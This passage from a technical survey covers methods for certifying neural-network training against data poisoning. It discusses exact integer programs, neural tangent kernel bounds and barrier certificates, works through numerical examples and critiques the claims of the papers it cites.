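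θᵢ(t+1) = θᵢ(t) − 0.05·(θ₁(t) + θ₂(t) − z̄(t)).

Adding the two equations shows that the sum follows the original example exactly, with its factor of 0.9 and its worst case of 0.497. Poison always moves both parameters by the same amount. A box can't represent this constraint, so it also contains points where one parameter has risen and the other has fallen. Training never corrects such a difference, because only the sum affects the loss. If the solver replaces the reachable set with a box after every step, each interval's half-width grows by 0.025 per step.

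Programs that cover several steps avoid this loss within each window of steps, and a box replaces the reachable set only between windows.

| Method | Bound on the shift of θ₁ + θ₂ after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 58.2 |
| Exact program, 1 step at a time | 2.50 |
| Exact program, 5 steps at a time | 2.05 |
| Exact program, 10 steps at a time | 1.63 |
| Exact program, 25 steps at a time | 0.93 |
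| Exact program, all 50 steps | 0.497 |

A better-shaped set also helps. *Abstract Gradient Training* describes polyhedral sets, which bound chosen combinations of parameters as well as single ones. Adding an upper and a lower limit on θ₁ + θ₂ to the box restores the factor of 0.9 even with one step per program. The useful combination is obvious in this example, but a network with a thousand parameters has about half a million pairs, and nobody knows in advance which combinations matter.

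Joint programs also give tighter bounds when the attacker's budget applies to the whole dataset. Suppose the attacker may poison 50 of 1,000 samples. A program for one step has no record of how many poisoned samples appeared in earlier batches, so it must allow every sample in each batch of 20 to be poisoned, which gives a bound of 9.95. A program for the whole run has one binary variable per sample and limits their total to 50. When the order of the samples is known, this gives the true worst case, 2.305. If training makes several passes over the data, the joint program also ensures that a poisoned sample has the same altered value each time it appears.

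### The whole run in one program

A program for the whole run needs a copy of the parameters for every step and binary variables for every neuron, sample and step. With 20 hidden neurons, batches of 100 and 50 steps, the ReLUs alone need 100,000 binary variables. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues therefore tested such a program on a very small problem, a classifier with 10 parameters trained for 14 steps on 128 half-moons samples, where the attacker could flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter intervals, with the computing time in brackets.

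| Steps per program | Interval arithmetic | Linear relaxation | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 (2 s) | 311 (66 s) | 199 (5 min) |
| 3 | – | 275 (60 s) | 79 (15 h) |
| 5 | – | 244 (86 s) | 52 (15 h) |
| 7 | – | 229 (105 s) | 65 (19 h) |
| 14 (all) | – | 208 (157 s) | 15 (54 min) |

The program for the whole run gave the tightest bounds and was far faster to solve than programs for three to seven steps. This is probably because it starts from one known parameter vector, whereas each window after the first starts from a box of possible parameters, which leaves the solver many more cases to rule out. The seven-step programs gave wider bounds than the five-step ones, perhaps because the solver stopped each calculation after an hour.

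The linear relaxation replaces the difficult constraints in the program with linear ones that still allow every real possibility. For a product c = a·b of two unknowns, it uses four linear inequalities, known as the McCormick envelope. If a and b can range from 0 to 1, then at a = b = 0.5 these inequalities allow any c from 0 to 0.5, although the true value is 0.25. The relaxation also lets binary variables take fractional values, so an attacker allowed one label flip can instead flip each of ten labels by a tenth.

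Sosnin and colleagues tested these two simplifications separately. For the whole run, linearising the products while keeping the binary variables widened the result only from 15.3 to 16.6. Keeping the products exact but letting the binary variables take fractional values widened it to 202 and took more than nine hours. In this problem, nearly all the gain in tightness comes from keeping the variables binary.

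Training the model on all 128 datasets with one flipped label showed that every exact bound was tight, because at least one flip reached it. For a single flip, this enumeration makes the integer program unnecessary. Enumeration soon becomes impractical as the number of flips grows, since there are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and it can't cover continuous changes to features.

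Exact intervals still left a small gap between the certified predictions and the truly safe ones, because the final box again omits the dependencies between parameters. Sosnin and colleagues closed this gap in their 2026 mixed-integer paper by putting the test into the same program as the training, so that the solver maximises the number of test errors directly. Their method is complete as well as sound, so it certifies every true claim if the solver has enough time. As before, the result holds for one seed.

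Every poisoned dataset the solver finds is a real attack and gives a lower limit on the worst damage, while relaxations of the program give an upper limit. The upper limit is a valid certificate even if the solver stops early, and the answer is exact once the two limits meet. Tighter bounds on the trained model's outputs for the test samples lowered the upper limit faster but hardly helped the solver find attacks. To find attacks, Sosnin and colleagues added a search that swaps a few poisoned samples for clean ones and retrains the model.

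All the experiments used linear models, with at most 320 training samples and one hour of computing per problem. On a half-moons problem with 100 samples, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. For more flips, it gave only upper limits on the damage. The earlier interval and single-step methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all these settings. On a diabetes regression problem, the attacker could shift 50 of 320 labels by up to 0.5 and tried to keep the training loss high. The best attack made the loss oscillate, so training never settled.

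The two research groups describe the scope of these methods differently. *Abstract Gradient Training*, by Sosnin and colleagues, states that the work of Lorenz's group covers only one step per program and only small changes to all training samples. It is right about the single step, and *MIBP-Cert* calls longer programs possible in principle but too computationally demanding. The restriction to small changes applies to FullCert but not to *MIBP-Cert*, whose survey experiments use different constraints. *MIBP-Cert* can also limit the number of poisoned samples, but only if each step uses the whole dataset. The 2026 paper, which adds the test, describes the Sosnin group's earlier programs as covering single steps, although *Abstract Gradient Training* contains the 14-step program above.

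### Very wide networks

All these programs grow with the number of neurons and steps. For extremely wide networks, theory provides a way to avoid both kinds of growth. With suitable scaling, each parameter of a very wide network moves so little during training that the network's output is almost a linear function of its parameters. In the limit of infinite width, this approximation becomes exact, and a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel determines the result of training. The kernel measures how strongly a gradient step on one input changes the output for another.

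If training continues until the squared loss on the training data reaches zero, the output for a test input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ cᵢ(x)·(yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ)),

where f₀ is the untrained network, yᵢ is the label of training sample xᵢ, and the weights cᵢ(x) depend on the kernel and the inputs but not on the labels. The number of steps has disappeared from the formula, and so have the parameters.

Under squared loss, the worst label flips are easy to find. Suppose four training samples have labels of +1 and weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and f₀ is zero. The output is 1, so the predicted class is +1. Flipping the first label lowers the output by 0.8 to 0.2, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −0.4. No single flip changes the predicted class, but some pairs do.

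With the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights, no such formula exists, and finding the worst flips requires an integer program. The trained model is a support vector machine, which a few conditions identify. Each training sample has an influence between zero and a fixed maximum. The influence is zero if the model classifies the sample correctly by more than the required margin, at the maximum if the sample falls short of the margin, and in between only if the sample lies exactly on it. Binary variables express these cases, and one more per sample indicates whether the attacker has flipped its label. Every remaining product contains a binary variable, so linear inequalities can represent it exactly. The size of the program depends on the number of samples, not on the width of the network or the length of training.

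In the mixed-integer paper, Sosnin and colleagues cite kernel-based certificates against label poisoning for graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite each other. These certificates are sound and complete for the kernel model, but the kernel only approximates a network of finite width, and Sosnin and colleagues note that the guarantees may be incomplete for such networks. The certificates may also be unsound unless the approximation error is bounded, because a real network can make a mistake that its kernel model does not.

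Exact results are also harder to get when the attacker changes more than labels. Altered features change the kernel, usually through complicated functions that an integer program can only bound. The same applies to adding or deleting links in a graph, because a graph network mixes each item's features with those of its neighbours.

In the infinite-width limit, the kernel does not depend on the random initial weights, so initialization affects the prediction only through the untrained network f₀, whose outputs are Gaussian. In the formula for squared loss, f₀ contributes f₀(x) − Σ cᵢ(x)·f₀(xᵢ), which contains no labels. A given set of label flips therefore shifts the prediction by the same amount for every seed, and seeds differ only in how far the clean prediction lies from the decision boundary. If the contribution from f₀ has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the four-sample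 example, the prediction withstands the worst single flip in 97.7% of training runs.

At finite width, the kernel depends on the seed and changes during training. The infinite-width model also rules out the early sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues measured in ResNet-20, because under squared loss with a small learning rate, two linearised networks with slightly different outputs never move further apart. A kernel certificate is therefore weak evidence about networks in which a tiny early change leads training to a different solution.

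## Barrier certificates for the training process

Reachability methods compute the region of parameters that training can reach, then check whether the model is bad anywhere in it. A barrier certificate proves, without computing that region, that training can't reach the bad parameters. The certificate is a function B (which no longer denotes the batch) that assigns a number to each parameter vector. B is low where training starts and high where the model is bad, and a proof shows that training steps can't take it from low to high.

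Taheri and colleagues applied this method to data poisoning in December 2025. Taheri and Zamani then extended it to training with randomness in an ICML 2026 paper.

### Safe parameters and the certified radius

Taheri and colleagues measure harm by the drop in test accuracy compared with a model trained on clean data. The developer chooses a tolerance, and a parameter vector is safe if its drop is within that tolerance. If clean training reaches 98% and the tolerance is 8 percentage points, the safe set contains every vector with at least 90% accuracy, and the unsafe set contains all others. A developer without clean data can use any required accuracy as the baseline.

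The task is to find the largest perturbation radius δ for which training ends in the safe set under every permitted attack. Interval methods and integer programs usually fix δ instead and calculate the possible damage.

The guarantee covers accuracy on the whole test set, so the developer can't use it to determine which inputs the model will get right. An attack that causes errors on a few chosen inputs can leave the parameters in the safe set. A backdoor can do the same if its trigger never appears in the test data.

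### Three conditions for training without chance

A function B is a barrier certificate for radius δ, in the definition of Taheri and colleagues, if it meets three conditions:

- Start: B(θ) ≤ 0 for every θ in the initial set.
- Separation: B(θ) > 0 for every θ in the unsafe set.
- Step: if B(θ) ≤ 0, then B(f(θ, batch)) ≤ 0 for every batch that the attacker can produce within radius δ.

The proof is by induction over training steps. B is at most zero at the start, and the step condition keeps it at most zero after every update, whatever the attacker does. So B(θ(T)) ≤ 0 at the end of training, and since B is positive on the whole unsafe set, θ(T) must be safe.

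In the mean-estimation example, this takes one line of arithmetic. Let the true mean be 0, and suppose that the clean batch averages always lie between −1 and 1. As before, the attacker can shift each average by up to 0.5. Training starts with |θ| ≤ 1, and an estimate is unsafe if |θ| ≥ 2. Then B(θ) = |θ| − 1.5 is a barrier. It is at most −0.5 on the initial set and at least 0.5 on the unsafe set, and one step from any |θ| ≤ 1.5 leads to at most

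0.9 · 1.5 + 0.1 · (1 + 0.5) = 1.5.

This single check covers any number of steps, whereas interval arithmetic gave a bound of 58.2 after 50 steps for the poison alone. The same calculation gives the certified radius. A barrier of this form exists as long as 1 + ρδ is less than 2, so with 5% of each batch poisoned, every δ below 20 is safe.

Barrier certificates come from control theory. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) wanted to prove that software-controlled machines never enter a dangerous state. Almost all methods at the time computed reachable sets, which is hard for nonlinear systems with unknown disturbances. Their systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. During continuous motion, a trajectory can escape only by crossing the surface B = 0, so controlling B near that surface is enough. A jump can pass over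 the surface, so they require B ≤ 0 after every jump that starts from B ≤ 0. A training step is a jump, and the step condition above has the same form.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also showed that if polynomials describe the system, convex optimisation can find the coefficients of a polynomial B. This approach doesn't scale to neural networks, because even a quadratic polynomial in a million parameters has about 500 billion coefficients. Taheri and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to serve as B.

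The paper describes its conditions as independent of the architecture, the optimiser and the attack strategy, since these affect training only through f. With momentum or Adam, however, either B must take the optimiser's running averages as inputs or the step condition must hold for every value those averages could have.

### How untrained parameters can count as safe

Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, point out that a barrier is useful only if the initial and unsafe sets don't overlap. The two sets overlap if "safe" means an accuracy of at least 90%, because an untrained classifier with ten classes gets only about 10% of the test set right. B would then have to be both positive and at most zero at the initial parameters, which is impossible.

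Taheri and colleagues deal with this in their proof by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one at the same stage of training. Before training, both models guess at random, so the drop in accuracy is about zero and the initial parameters count as safe. But the clean model's accuracy rises during training, so a parameter vector with 10% accuracy is safe at step 0 and unsafe at the end. This violates the three conditions, which require a fixed unsafe set. With a fixed baseline of 98%, the drop at the start is 88 points, so the initial parameters no longer count as safe and the argument fails.

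In practice, Taheri and colleagues label only final parameters as safe or unsafe, so a more favourable reading is that the unsafe set consists of bad final parameters alone. The initial parameters are then outside this set unless training can end where it might have started, which could happen if an attack stops the model from learning.

A more reliable solution is to let B depend on the step number as well. The start condition then applies to B(θ, 0), the separation condition to B(θ, T), and the step condition leads from B(θ, t) ≤ 0 to B(θ, t+1) ≤ 0 at the new parameters. The induction works as before, but the unsafe set now matters only at the end. If the estimate in the example can start anywhere up to |θ| = 3, well inside the unsafe set, a suitable barrier is

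B(θ, t) = |θ| − 1.5 − 1.5 · 0.9^t.

The region where B ≤ 0 extends to 3 at the start of training and shrinks to 1.508 by step 50. A developer who fine-tunes a model that already meets the accuracy requirement doesn't need this change, because training starts in the safe set.

### Conditions for training with chance

Worst-case conditions fail if the noise has no upper limit. If the clean batch averages follow a normal distribution, one extreme draw can push θ past any boundary, so no barrier can meet the step condition for every draw. Taheri and Zamani require it only on average. For a target safety probability p, they look for a function B(θ, t) with these properties:

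- Start: B(θ, 0) ≤ 1 − p for every θ in the initial set.
- Separation: B(θ, T) ≥ 1 for every θ in the unsafe set.
- Step: E[B(f(θ, batch, w), t+1)] ≤ B(θ, t) for every θ and every attack within radius δ, where the average is over the random draw w.

A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. If all three conditions hold, training ends outside the unsafe set with probability at least p.

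The proof combines the step condition with Markov's inequality. Since B never rises on average, its average at the end of training is at most its value at the start, which is at most 1 − p. Every unsafe θ(T) has B ≥ 1, so

P(θ(T) is unsafe) ≤ P(B(θ(T), T) ≥ 1) ≤ E[B(θ(T), T)] ≤ 1 − p.

The second inequality is Markov's, which requires B to be non-negative. Taheri and Zamani don't list this requirement, but Oumer and colleagues do. The theorem is false without it. Suppose half of all training runs end unsafe. Let B be 0 at every step before the last, and at the last step let it be 1 for unsafe parameters and −1 for safe ones. Its average is always 0, so it meets all three conditions with p = 1, although half the runs fail. Requiring B ≥ 0 at the final step is enough, because the step condition then makes B non-negative at all earlier steps.

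The proof also covers an attacker who chooses each batch after seeing the current parameters, because the step condition holds separately for every θ. The proof requires only the average of B(θ(0), 0) to be at most 1 − p, so the developer can average over random initial weights instead of using the worst case.

### A barrier built by hand

We can construct such a barrier by hand for the running example. The clean batch averages have mean 0, but they can now take any value. The attacker controls a fraction ρ of each batch and moves each of those samples by at most δ, so the mean of the batch average shifts by at most s = ρδ. Let v be an upper bound on the variance of the poisoned batch average. We call an estimate θ unsafe if |θ| ≥ R. An error of θ raises the expected loss by ½θ², so with R = 2 an estimate is safe if it raises the expected loss by less than 2.

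The construction starts from the average of θ² after one step:

E[θ(t+1)²] ≤ (0.9|θ(t)| + 0.1s)² + 0.01v ≤ 0.9θ(t)² + 0.1(s² + 0.1v)

The second inequality holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) notes that conditions of the form E[B(next)] ≤ aB + b are common in control theory. The function B = θ² satisfies one with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1(s² + 0.1v).

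Applying this inequality to each of the remaining T − t steps gives an upper limit on the average of the final θ². Dividing it by R² gives the barrier:

B(θ, t) = [0.9^(T−t) θ² + (1 − 0.9^(T−t))(s² + 0.1v)] / R²

At the end of training, B equals θ²/R², which is never negative and is at least 1 on the unsafe set. To check the step condition, write k for 0.9^(T−t−1) and insert the limit on θ(t+1)² into B(θ(t+1), t+1):

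E[B(θ(t+1), t+1)] ≤ [k(0.9θ(t)² + 0.1(s² + 0.1v)) + (1 − k)(s² + 0.1v)] / R²

The terms with s² + 0.1v add up to (1 − 0.9k)(s² + 0.1v). Since 0.9k is 0.9^(T−t), the right-hand side equals B(θ(t), t).

With 50 steps, |θ(0)| ≤ 1, s = 0.5, v = 1 and R = 2, the largest starting value of B is

(0.0052 · 1 + 0.9948 · 0.35) / 4 ≈ 0.088,

so training ends unsafe in at most about 9% of runs. The table shows how this bound responds to changes in one quantity at a time.

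| Change to the example | Bound on the probability of ending unsafe |
|---|---|
| None (ρ = 5%, δ = 10) | 8.8% |
| Training can start anywhere up to \|θ\| = 3 | 9.9% |
| 10 steps instead of 50 | 14.4% |
| 500 steps instead of 50 | 8.8% |
| Variance limit v of 4 instead of 1 | 16.3% |
| δ = 20, or ρ = 10% | 27.5% |

Because of the contraction, even starting at |θ| = 3, inside the unsafe set, raises the bound by only one percentage point. Longer training lowers the bound at first and then leaves it almost unchanged. The bound depends on the attack only through the product ρδ, so doubling the poisoned fraction has the same effect as doubling the radius.

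For 90% safety, the starting value of B must be at most 0.1. Solving for s gives

s² ≤ (0.1R² − 0.9^50) / (1 − 0.9^50) − 0.1v ≈ 0.297,

so ρδ can be at most 0.545. The largest certified radius is therefore about 10.9 if the attacker controls 5% of each batch and 0.545 if the attacker controls all of it.

Taheri and colleagues treat the poisoned fraction as unknown and state that it does not appear in their certificate. In this example, a radius that holds for every fraction can be at most 0.545, a twentieth of the radius that is safe when the fraction is 5%. The equation s = ρδ holds only if the attacker's budget applies to each batch. If the budget applied to the whole dataset, this barrier would need s = δ, and a better barrier would take the attacker's remaining budget as another input.

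The limit v also depends on what the attacker knows. If the attacker must choose a shift before seeing the batch, v can stay at the variance of the clean batch averages. An attacker who sees the batch first can raise the variance by pushing high averages up and low ones down. Allowing for this adds 0.2s√v to s² + 0.1v, where v is now the clean variance, and raises the bound from 8.8% to 11.3%.

Random control of the samples also adds variance. In the single-sample version of the example, the clean variance is 1, and the attacker controls the sample with probability ρ but doesn't see its value. The variance can then reach 1 + ρ(1 − ρ)δ², so the radius δ affects the bound through the variance as well as through s. At ρ = 5%, the certified radius for 90% safety falls from 10.9 to 6.4.

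### Looser and tighter barriers

The bound of 8.8% is far above the true risk if the noise is normally distributed. With a variance of 1 and an attacker who always pushes upwards, training ends in an unsafe state in about three runs out of 100 billion. Most of the gap comes from Markov's inequality, which uses only the average of θ² and so must allow for distributions with rare but very large values.

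A barrier that grows faster with |θ| can exploit thin tails. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, use exponential barriers for robots with normally distributed noise because they give stronger guarantees than polynomials. In the running example, one can start from the final value

B(θ, T) = e^(−λR) · (e^(λθ) + e^(−λθ)),

which is positive everywhere and at least 1 on the unsafe set for any λ > 0. The formula for the average of an exponential of a normal variable then gives B at earlier steps:

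B(θ, t) = e^(−λR) · (e^(λqθ) + e^(−λqθ)) · e^(λs(1−q) + λ²u/2)

Here q is 0.9^(T−t), and u is the variance that the remaining noise adds to θ(T). With λ = 28.5, the bound falls from 8.8% to about one in a billion. For 90% safety with 5% of each batch poisoned, a smaller λ raises the certified radius from 10.9 to 28.9. Both results assume normally distributed noise, whereas the quadratic barrier needs only a limit on the noise's variance.

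The tightest barrier is the true worst-case probability of ending unsafe, for every θ and every step. In principle, dynamic programming can find it by working backwards from the last step. Two recent papers on control build time-dependent certificates from this idea. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) reports tighter bounds than existing methods for systems that must avoid moving obstacles, and *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) also reports tighter bounds for systems that must reach a target safely.

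Older barriers for random systems did not depend on time. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* bounds the probability that a random system ever reaches the unsafe set. According to *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018), such guarantees over unlimited time assume that the system is stable and that the noise vanishes at its resting point. In the running example, the noise is normally distributed and never vanishes. It will eventually push the estimate past 2 if training continues forever, so no useful bound over unlimited time exists. In stochastic gradient descent generally, the sampling noise vanishes only where all samples have the same gradient, and poisoned samples can prevent that.

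Steinhardt and Tedrake relax the step condition instead, so that B may rise by a small amount on average at each step. Adding up these amounts gives a bound on the probability that the system leaves the safe set at any time before step T. With B = θ²/R², the permitted rise in the example is 0.00875 per step, and the bound after 50 steps is 0.25 + 50 · 0.00875, or 69%. It passes 100% after 86 steps. The much lower bound of 8.8% applies only to the final parameters. This lower bound is enough if the developer deploys only the finished model, but not if users rely on the model during training.

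The safety probability that a barrier certifies can depend more on the form chosen for B than on the system. Oumer and colleagues give an example with the update x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.05w(t), where w(t) is standard normal noise. The system starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe set lies between 1.6 and 1.9. After one step, the mean of x is at most 1.15, nine standard deviations below the unsafe set, so the system is almost certainly safe. Yet the best cubic polynomial B that their solver found certified a safety probability of only 0.6%. Polynomials of degree six and ten certified 10.8% and 38.9%. B has to be high between 1.6 and 1.9 but low on both sides, and polynomials of low degree can't change that quickly. Failing to find a barrier is therefore weak evidence that a training procedure is unsafe.

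## Learning a barrier from sampled training runs

For deep networks, where nobody can build a barrier by hand, Taheri and colleagues fit a neural network as the barrier. They train it on examples from thousands of poisoned models, whose final parameters they label safe or unsafe. *Neural Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Control Systems* (Taheri and Zamani, 2025) also uses neural barriers, but for control systems.

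### Fitting the barrier

To collect examples, Taheri and colleagues choose a range of perturbation radii. For each run they draw random initial parameters, poison the data with an attack of the chosen size, train the model and measure its test accuracy. They keep only the initial and final parameters.

The empirical radius is the largest radius within which every run ended safely. This estimate is optimistic because another attack of the same size might do more damage, so the certified radius must not exceed it. The paper's pseudocode instead uses the largest radius at which any run ended safely. The two definitions can give different values if accuracy rises and falls as the radius grows.

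Write [x]₊ for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The barrier network then minimises

average of [B(θ)]₊ over initial vectors
\+ average of [−B(θ)]₊ over unsafe final vectors
\+ average of [B(f(θ, batch))]₊ over collected vectors with B(θ) ≤ 0.

The three terms of the loss penalise violations of the start, separation and step conditions for deterministic training. If the loss can't reach zero, Taheri and colleagues lower the radius or collect more runs. They found that 1,000 runs are usually enough.

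A loss of zero is weak evidence on its own, since the function B = 0 achieves it without separating anything. Even a barrier that separates the examples may fail on new ones, because 4,000 runs give only 8,000 parameter vectors, and the MNIST model has about 1.2 million parameters. In a space with that many dimensions, a flat surface can separate 8,000 points under almost any labelling.

### Checking it on fresh runs

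Taheri and colleagues therefore train N new poisoned models and test the finished barrier on them. They look for the smallest margin m that satisfies

B(θ) ≤ m for every initial vector,
−B(θ) ≤ m for every unsafe final vector,
B(f(θ, batch)) ≤ m for every collected vector with B(θ) ≤ 0.

This is a scenario program, an optimisation problem whose constraints come from random samples. Since m is the only unknown, the solution is the largest of the left-hand sides. The barrier passes if m is negative, a condition that also rules out B = 0. The size of the margin has no meaning, because multiplying B by ten also multiplies m by ten.

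The violation probability ε is the chance that a new run, drawn in the same way, breaks one of these constraints. If that chance were above ε for the margin found, then all N validation runs must have avoided an event with probability ε, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to at most β gives

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

The formula does not depend on the model's size. With β = 0.0001, which Taheri and colleagues use throughout, 1,800 runs give an ε of 0.0051. An ε of 0.001 takes 9,206 runs at the same β, and an ε of 0.000001 takes about 9.2 million. Raising the confidence by reducing β to 0.00000001 only doubles the number of runs.

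### Experiments on three image datasets

The experiments trained models with 0.6 to 11 million parameters on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Taheri and colleagues poisoned the training images with three attacks: projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps that raise the model's loss; a backdoor attack; and Bullseye Polytope, which aims to make the model misclassify chosen inputs.

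| Dataset and model | Attack and norm | ρ | Empirical radius | Certified radius | ε | Models trained | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | PGD, maximum | 100% | 0.14 at 90% accuracy, 0.18 at 80% | 0.13, 0.16 | 0.005 | 5,800 | 53 min |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | PGD, Euclidean | 90% | 1.21 at 75%, 2.0 at 60% | 0.92, 1.67 | 0.013 | 3,700 | 84 min |
| SVHN, fully connected network | Backdoor, maximum | 10% | 0.25 at 80%, 0.35 at 60% | 0.23, 0.32 | 0.006 | 5,500 | 13 min |
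| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Bullseye Polytope, Euclidean | 20% | 0.61 at 70%, 0.84 at 60% | 0.52, 0.68 | 0.015 | 2,600 | 81 min |

These figures date from December 2025. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) is a later journal version. Taheri and Zamani used the same three datasets in their ICML 2026 paper.

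The certified radius was between 76% and 93% of the empirical one. Taheri and colleagues found that the two were closest when accuracy fell smoothly as the radius grew, which happened more often with strong models. But strong models take longer to train, so they had fewer validation runs and a higher ε. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, 200 validation runs gave an ε of 0.045.

The run times are surprisingly short. On a laptop, the MNIST runs averaged 0.55 seconds per model, including a 40-step attack on every training image. The ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 took under two seconds each on four H100 processors. Taheri and colleagues say the method is computationally demanding because it needs many training runs, so these times seem to include training. Very short training or small subsets of the data might explain them.

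The SVHN backdoor experiment gives another sign that the models may have been unusually fragile. Accuracy fell to about 60% although 90% of the training images were clean, and deleting the poisoned 10% would normally reduce accuracy only slightly.

### The comparison with RAB

Taheri and colleagues compare their results with *RAB* (2020), a defence based on randomised smoothing. The defender trains many models, each on the training data with different random noise added, and uses the prediction that most of them make. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had tested the idea on part of MNIST and found it feasible but of limited effectiveness.

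As Rose and Oprea (2026) explain in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, RAB adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set. The noisy dataset is then one long random vector. If an attacker moves r samples by δ each in the Euclidean norm, the centre of its distribution moves by δ√r. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes. Leaving aside changes to the test input, that class still wins as long as

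δ√r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and p = 99%, the right-hand side is 2.33. The certified radius is therefore 0.23 for 100 poisoned samples and 0.03 for 6,000.

The next table gives the radii under backdoor attacks. A dash means that RAB certified no radius.

| Dataset, ρ and norm | Required accuracy | Empirical radius | RAB | Learned barrier |
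|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 15%, maximum | 90% | 0.08 | – | 0.08 |
| | 80% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| | 60% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| SVHN, 10%, Euclidean | 80% | 0.09 | – | 0.06 |
| | 60% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | 40% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, 10%, maximum | 50% | 0.05 | – | 0.04 |
| | 40% | 0.09 | – | 0.07 |
| | 30% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The two columns measure different things, although the learned barrier gives a larger radius in every row and Taheri and colleagues call their guarantees stronger and tighter. RAB estimates its probabilities by sampling its own noise. AIhub's *generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains that more samples make a smoothing certificate more reliable, and that the certificate covers any input within the radius. The learned barrier instead relies on sampled attacks. Its radii are close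 to the empirical ones because both come from the same kind of attack, and the true worst-case radius may be well below both.

RAB requires the developer to deploy models trained on noisy data, a practical drawback that the barrier method avoids by leaving ordinary training unchanged. The comparison also uses an old baseline. Rose and Oprea describe several newer smoothing certificates. Their own method combines noise with random subsets of the data and covers limits on both the number of poisoned samples and the size of each change.

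### Unsafe runs that pass every check

A barrier proof follows training step by step, but the learned version tests the step condition only at the vectors that Taheri and colleagues collected. These come from the beginning and end of each run, so the test omits the vectors in between.

In the mean-estimation example, a training run can meet every constraint of the scenario program and still end unsafe. Suppose the barrier is B(θ) = |θ| − 1.5, estimates are unsafe when |θ| ≥ 2, and the attacker moves one sample in 20 by 50. If the clean averages are all 0 and training starts at 0, the estimate is 0.25 after one step and 2.49 after 50. The initial vector passes, since B is −1.5, and so does the first step, where B is −1.25. The final vector is unsafe and B is 0.99, as the separation condition requires.

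The violation happens at the ninth step, when the estimate goes from 1.42 to 1.53 and B changes sign. Any run that starts with B ≤ 0 and ends with B > 0 must have such a step, so checking B after every update would catch every such run. This requires one evaluation of the barrier per step and no extra training. The whole run must then count as one scenario. If each step counted separately, with a violation probability of 0.005, the probabilities would add up to 5 over 1,000 steps, which gives no useful bound on the probability that a run fails.

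The actual procedure excludes unsafe runs mainly through the empirical radius. A developer could get a bound more directly by training 1,800 fresh poisoned models and counting the unsafe ones. If there are none, then with 99.99% confidence at most 0.51% of such runs end unsafe. This uses the same formula as before and needs no barrier. A learned barrier that held along whole trajectories could still be useful during training, for example to stop a run before it becomes unsafe.

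Randomness in training adds a further difficulty. The step condition of Taheri and Zamani concerns the average of B over the random draw, but a training run contains only one draw per step, and B can rise in that draw even if it falls on average. Testing the condition therefore requires many draws from the same parameters, and their average has a sampling error too. The guarantee then involves three probabilities: one for the randomness of training, ε for new scenarios, and β for the validation sample.

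### Attacks outside the sample

Taheri and colleagues prove their certificate for parameters and perturbations drawn from a fixed distribution, and ε bounds the probability of a violation under that distribution. An attacker can choose an attack that the distribution almost never produces. The paper nevertheless describes the certificate as holding under worst-case poisoning, and states the theorem for all perturbations within the certified radius, "with the violation probability of at most ε".

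Suppose that in the mean-estimation example the developer samples attacks that move one data point per batch by 10, up or down at random. The moves largely cancel, and the final shift has a standard deviation of 0.115. If a shift of 0.45 or more counts as unsafe, fewer than one sampled attack in 200,000 is unsafe, so 1,800 runs would almost certainly all be safe. The developer would then certify a radius of 10 with an ε of 0.0051. But an attacker who always pushes upwards causes a shift of 0.497 every time, and the largest safe radius is about 9.

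A smaller ε would not solve this. The chance of sampling 50 upward pushes in a row is about 10^−15, which is far too small to detect by sampling training runs. Poisoning a real dataset involves millions of pixel values instead of 50 signs, so random sampling is even less likely to find the worst attack.

Taheri and colleagues sample from known attack methods, which is better than sampling at random, but these methods differ greatly in strength. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) compares three ways to lower a model's accuracy by changing each pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 8/255 (about 0.031). The method of *Learning to Confuse* (2019), which trains a network to generate the changes, lowered accuracy to 31%. "Unlearnable examples" lowered it to 20%, and the paper's own method lowered it to 6%, which is worse than guessing. A developer who sampled only the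 oldest of the three could have certified an accuracy of at least 30% at this radius, and the two later attacks would have lowered accuracy below that level.

The certificate concerns overall accuracy, but two of the attacks in the barrier experiments, the backdoor and Bullseye Polytope, are not meant to lower it. An attack designed to do so would be a harder test.

If the validation runs use radii spread evenly between zero and the certified radius, ε is an average over that range. An ε of 0.0051 could then mean that a tenth of the runs in the top 5% of the range fail and none fail elsewhere. A real attacker would probably use the full radius, so the validation runs should too.

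### A poisoned fraction that "need not be known"

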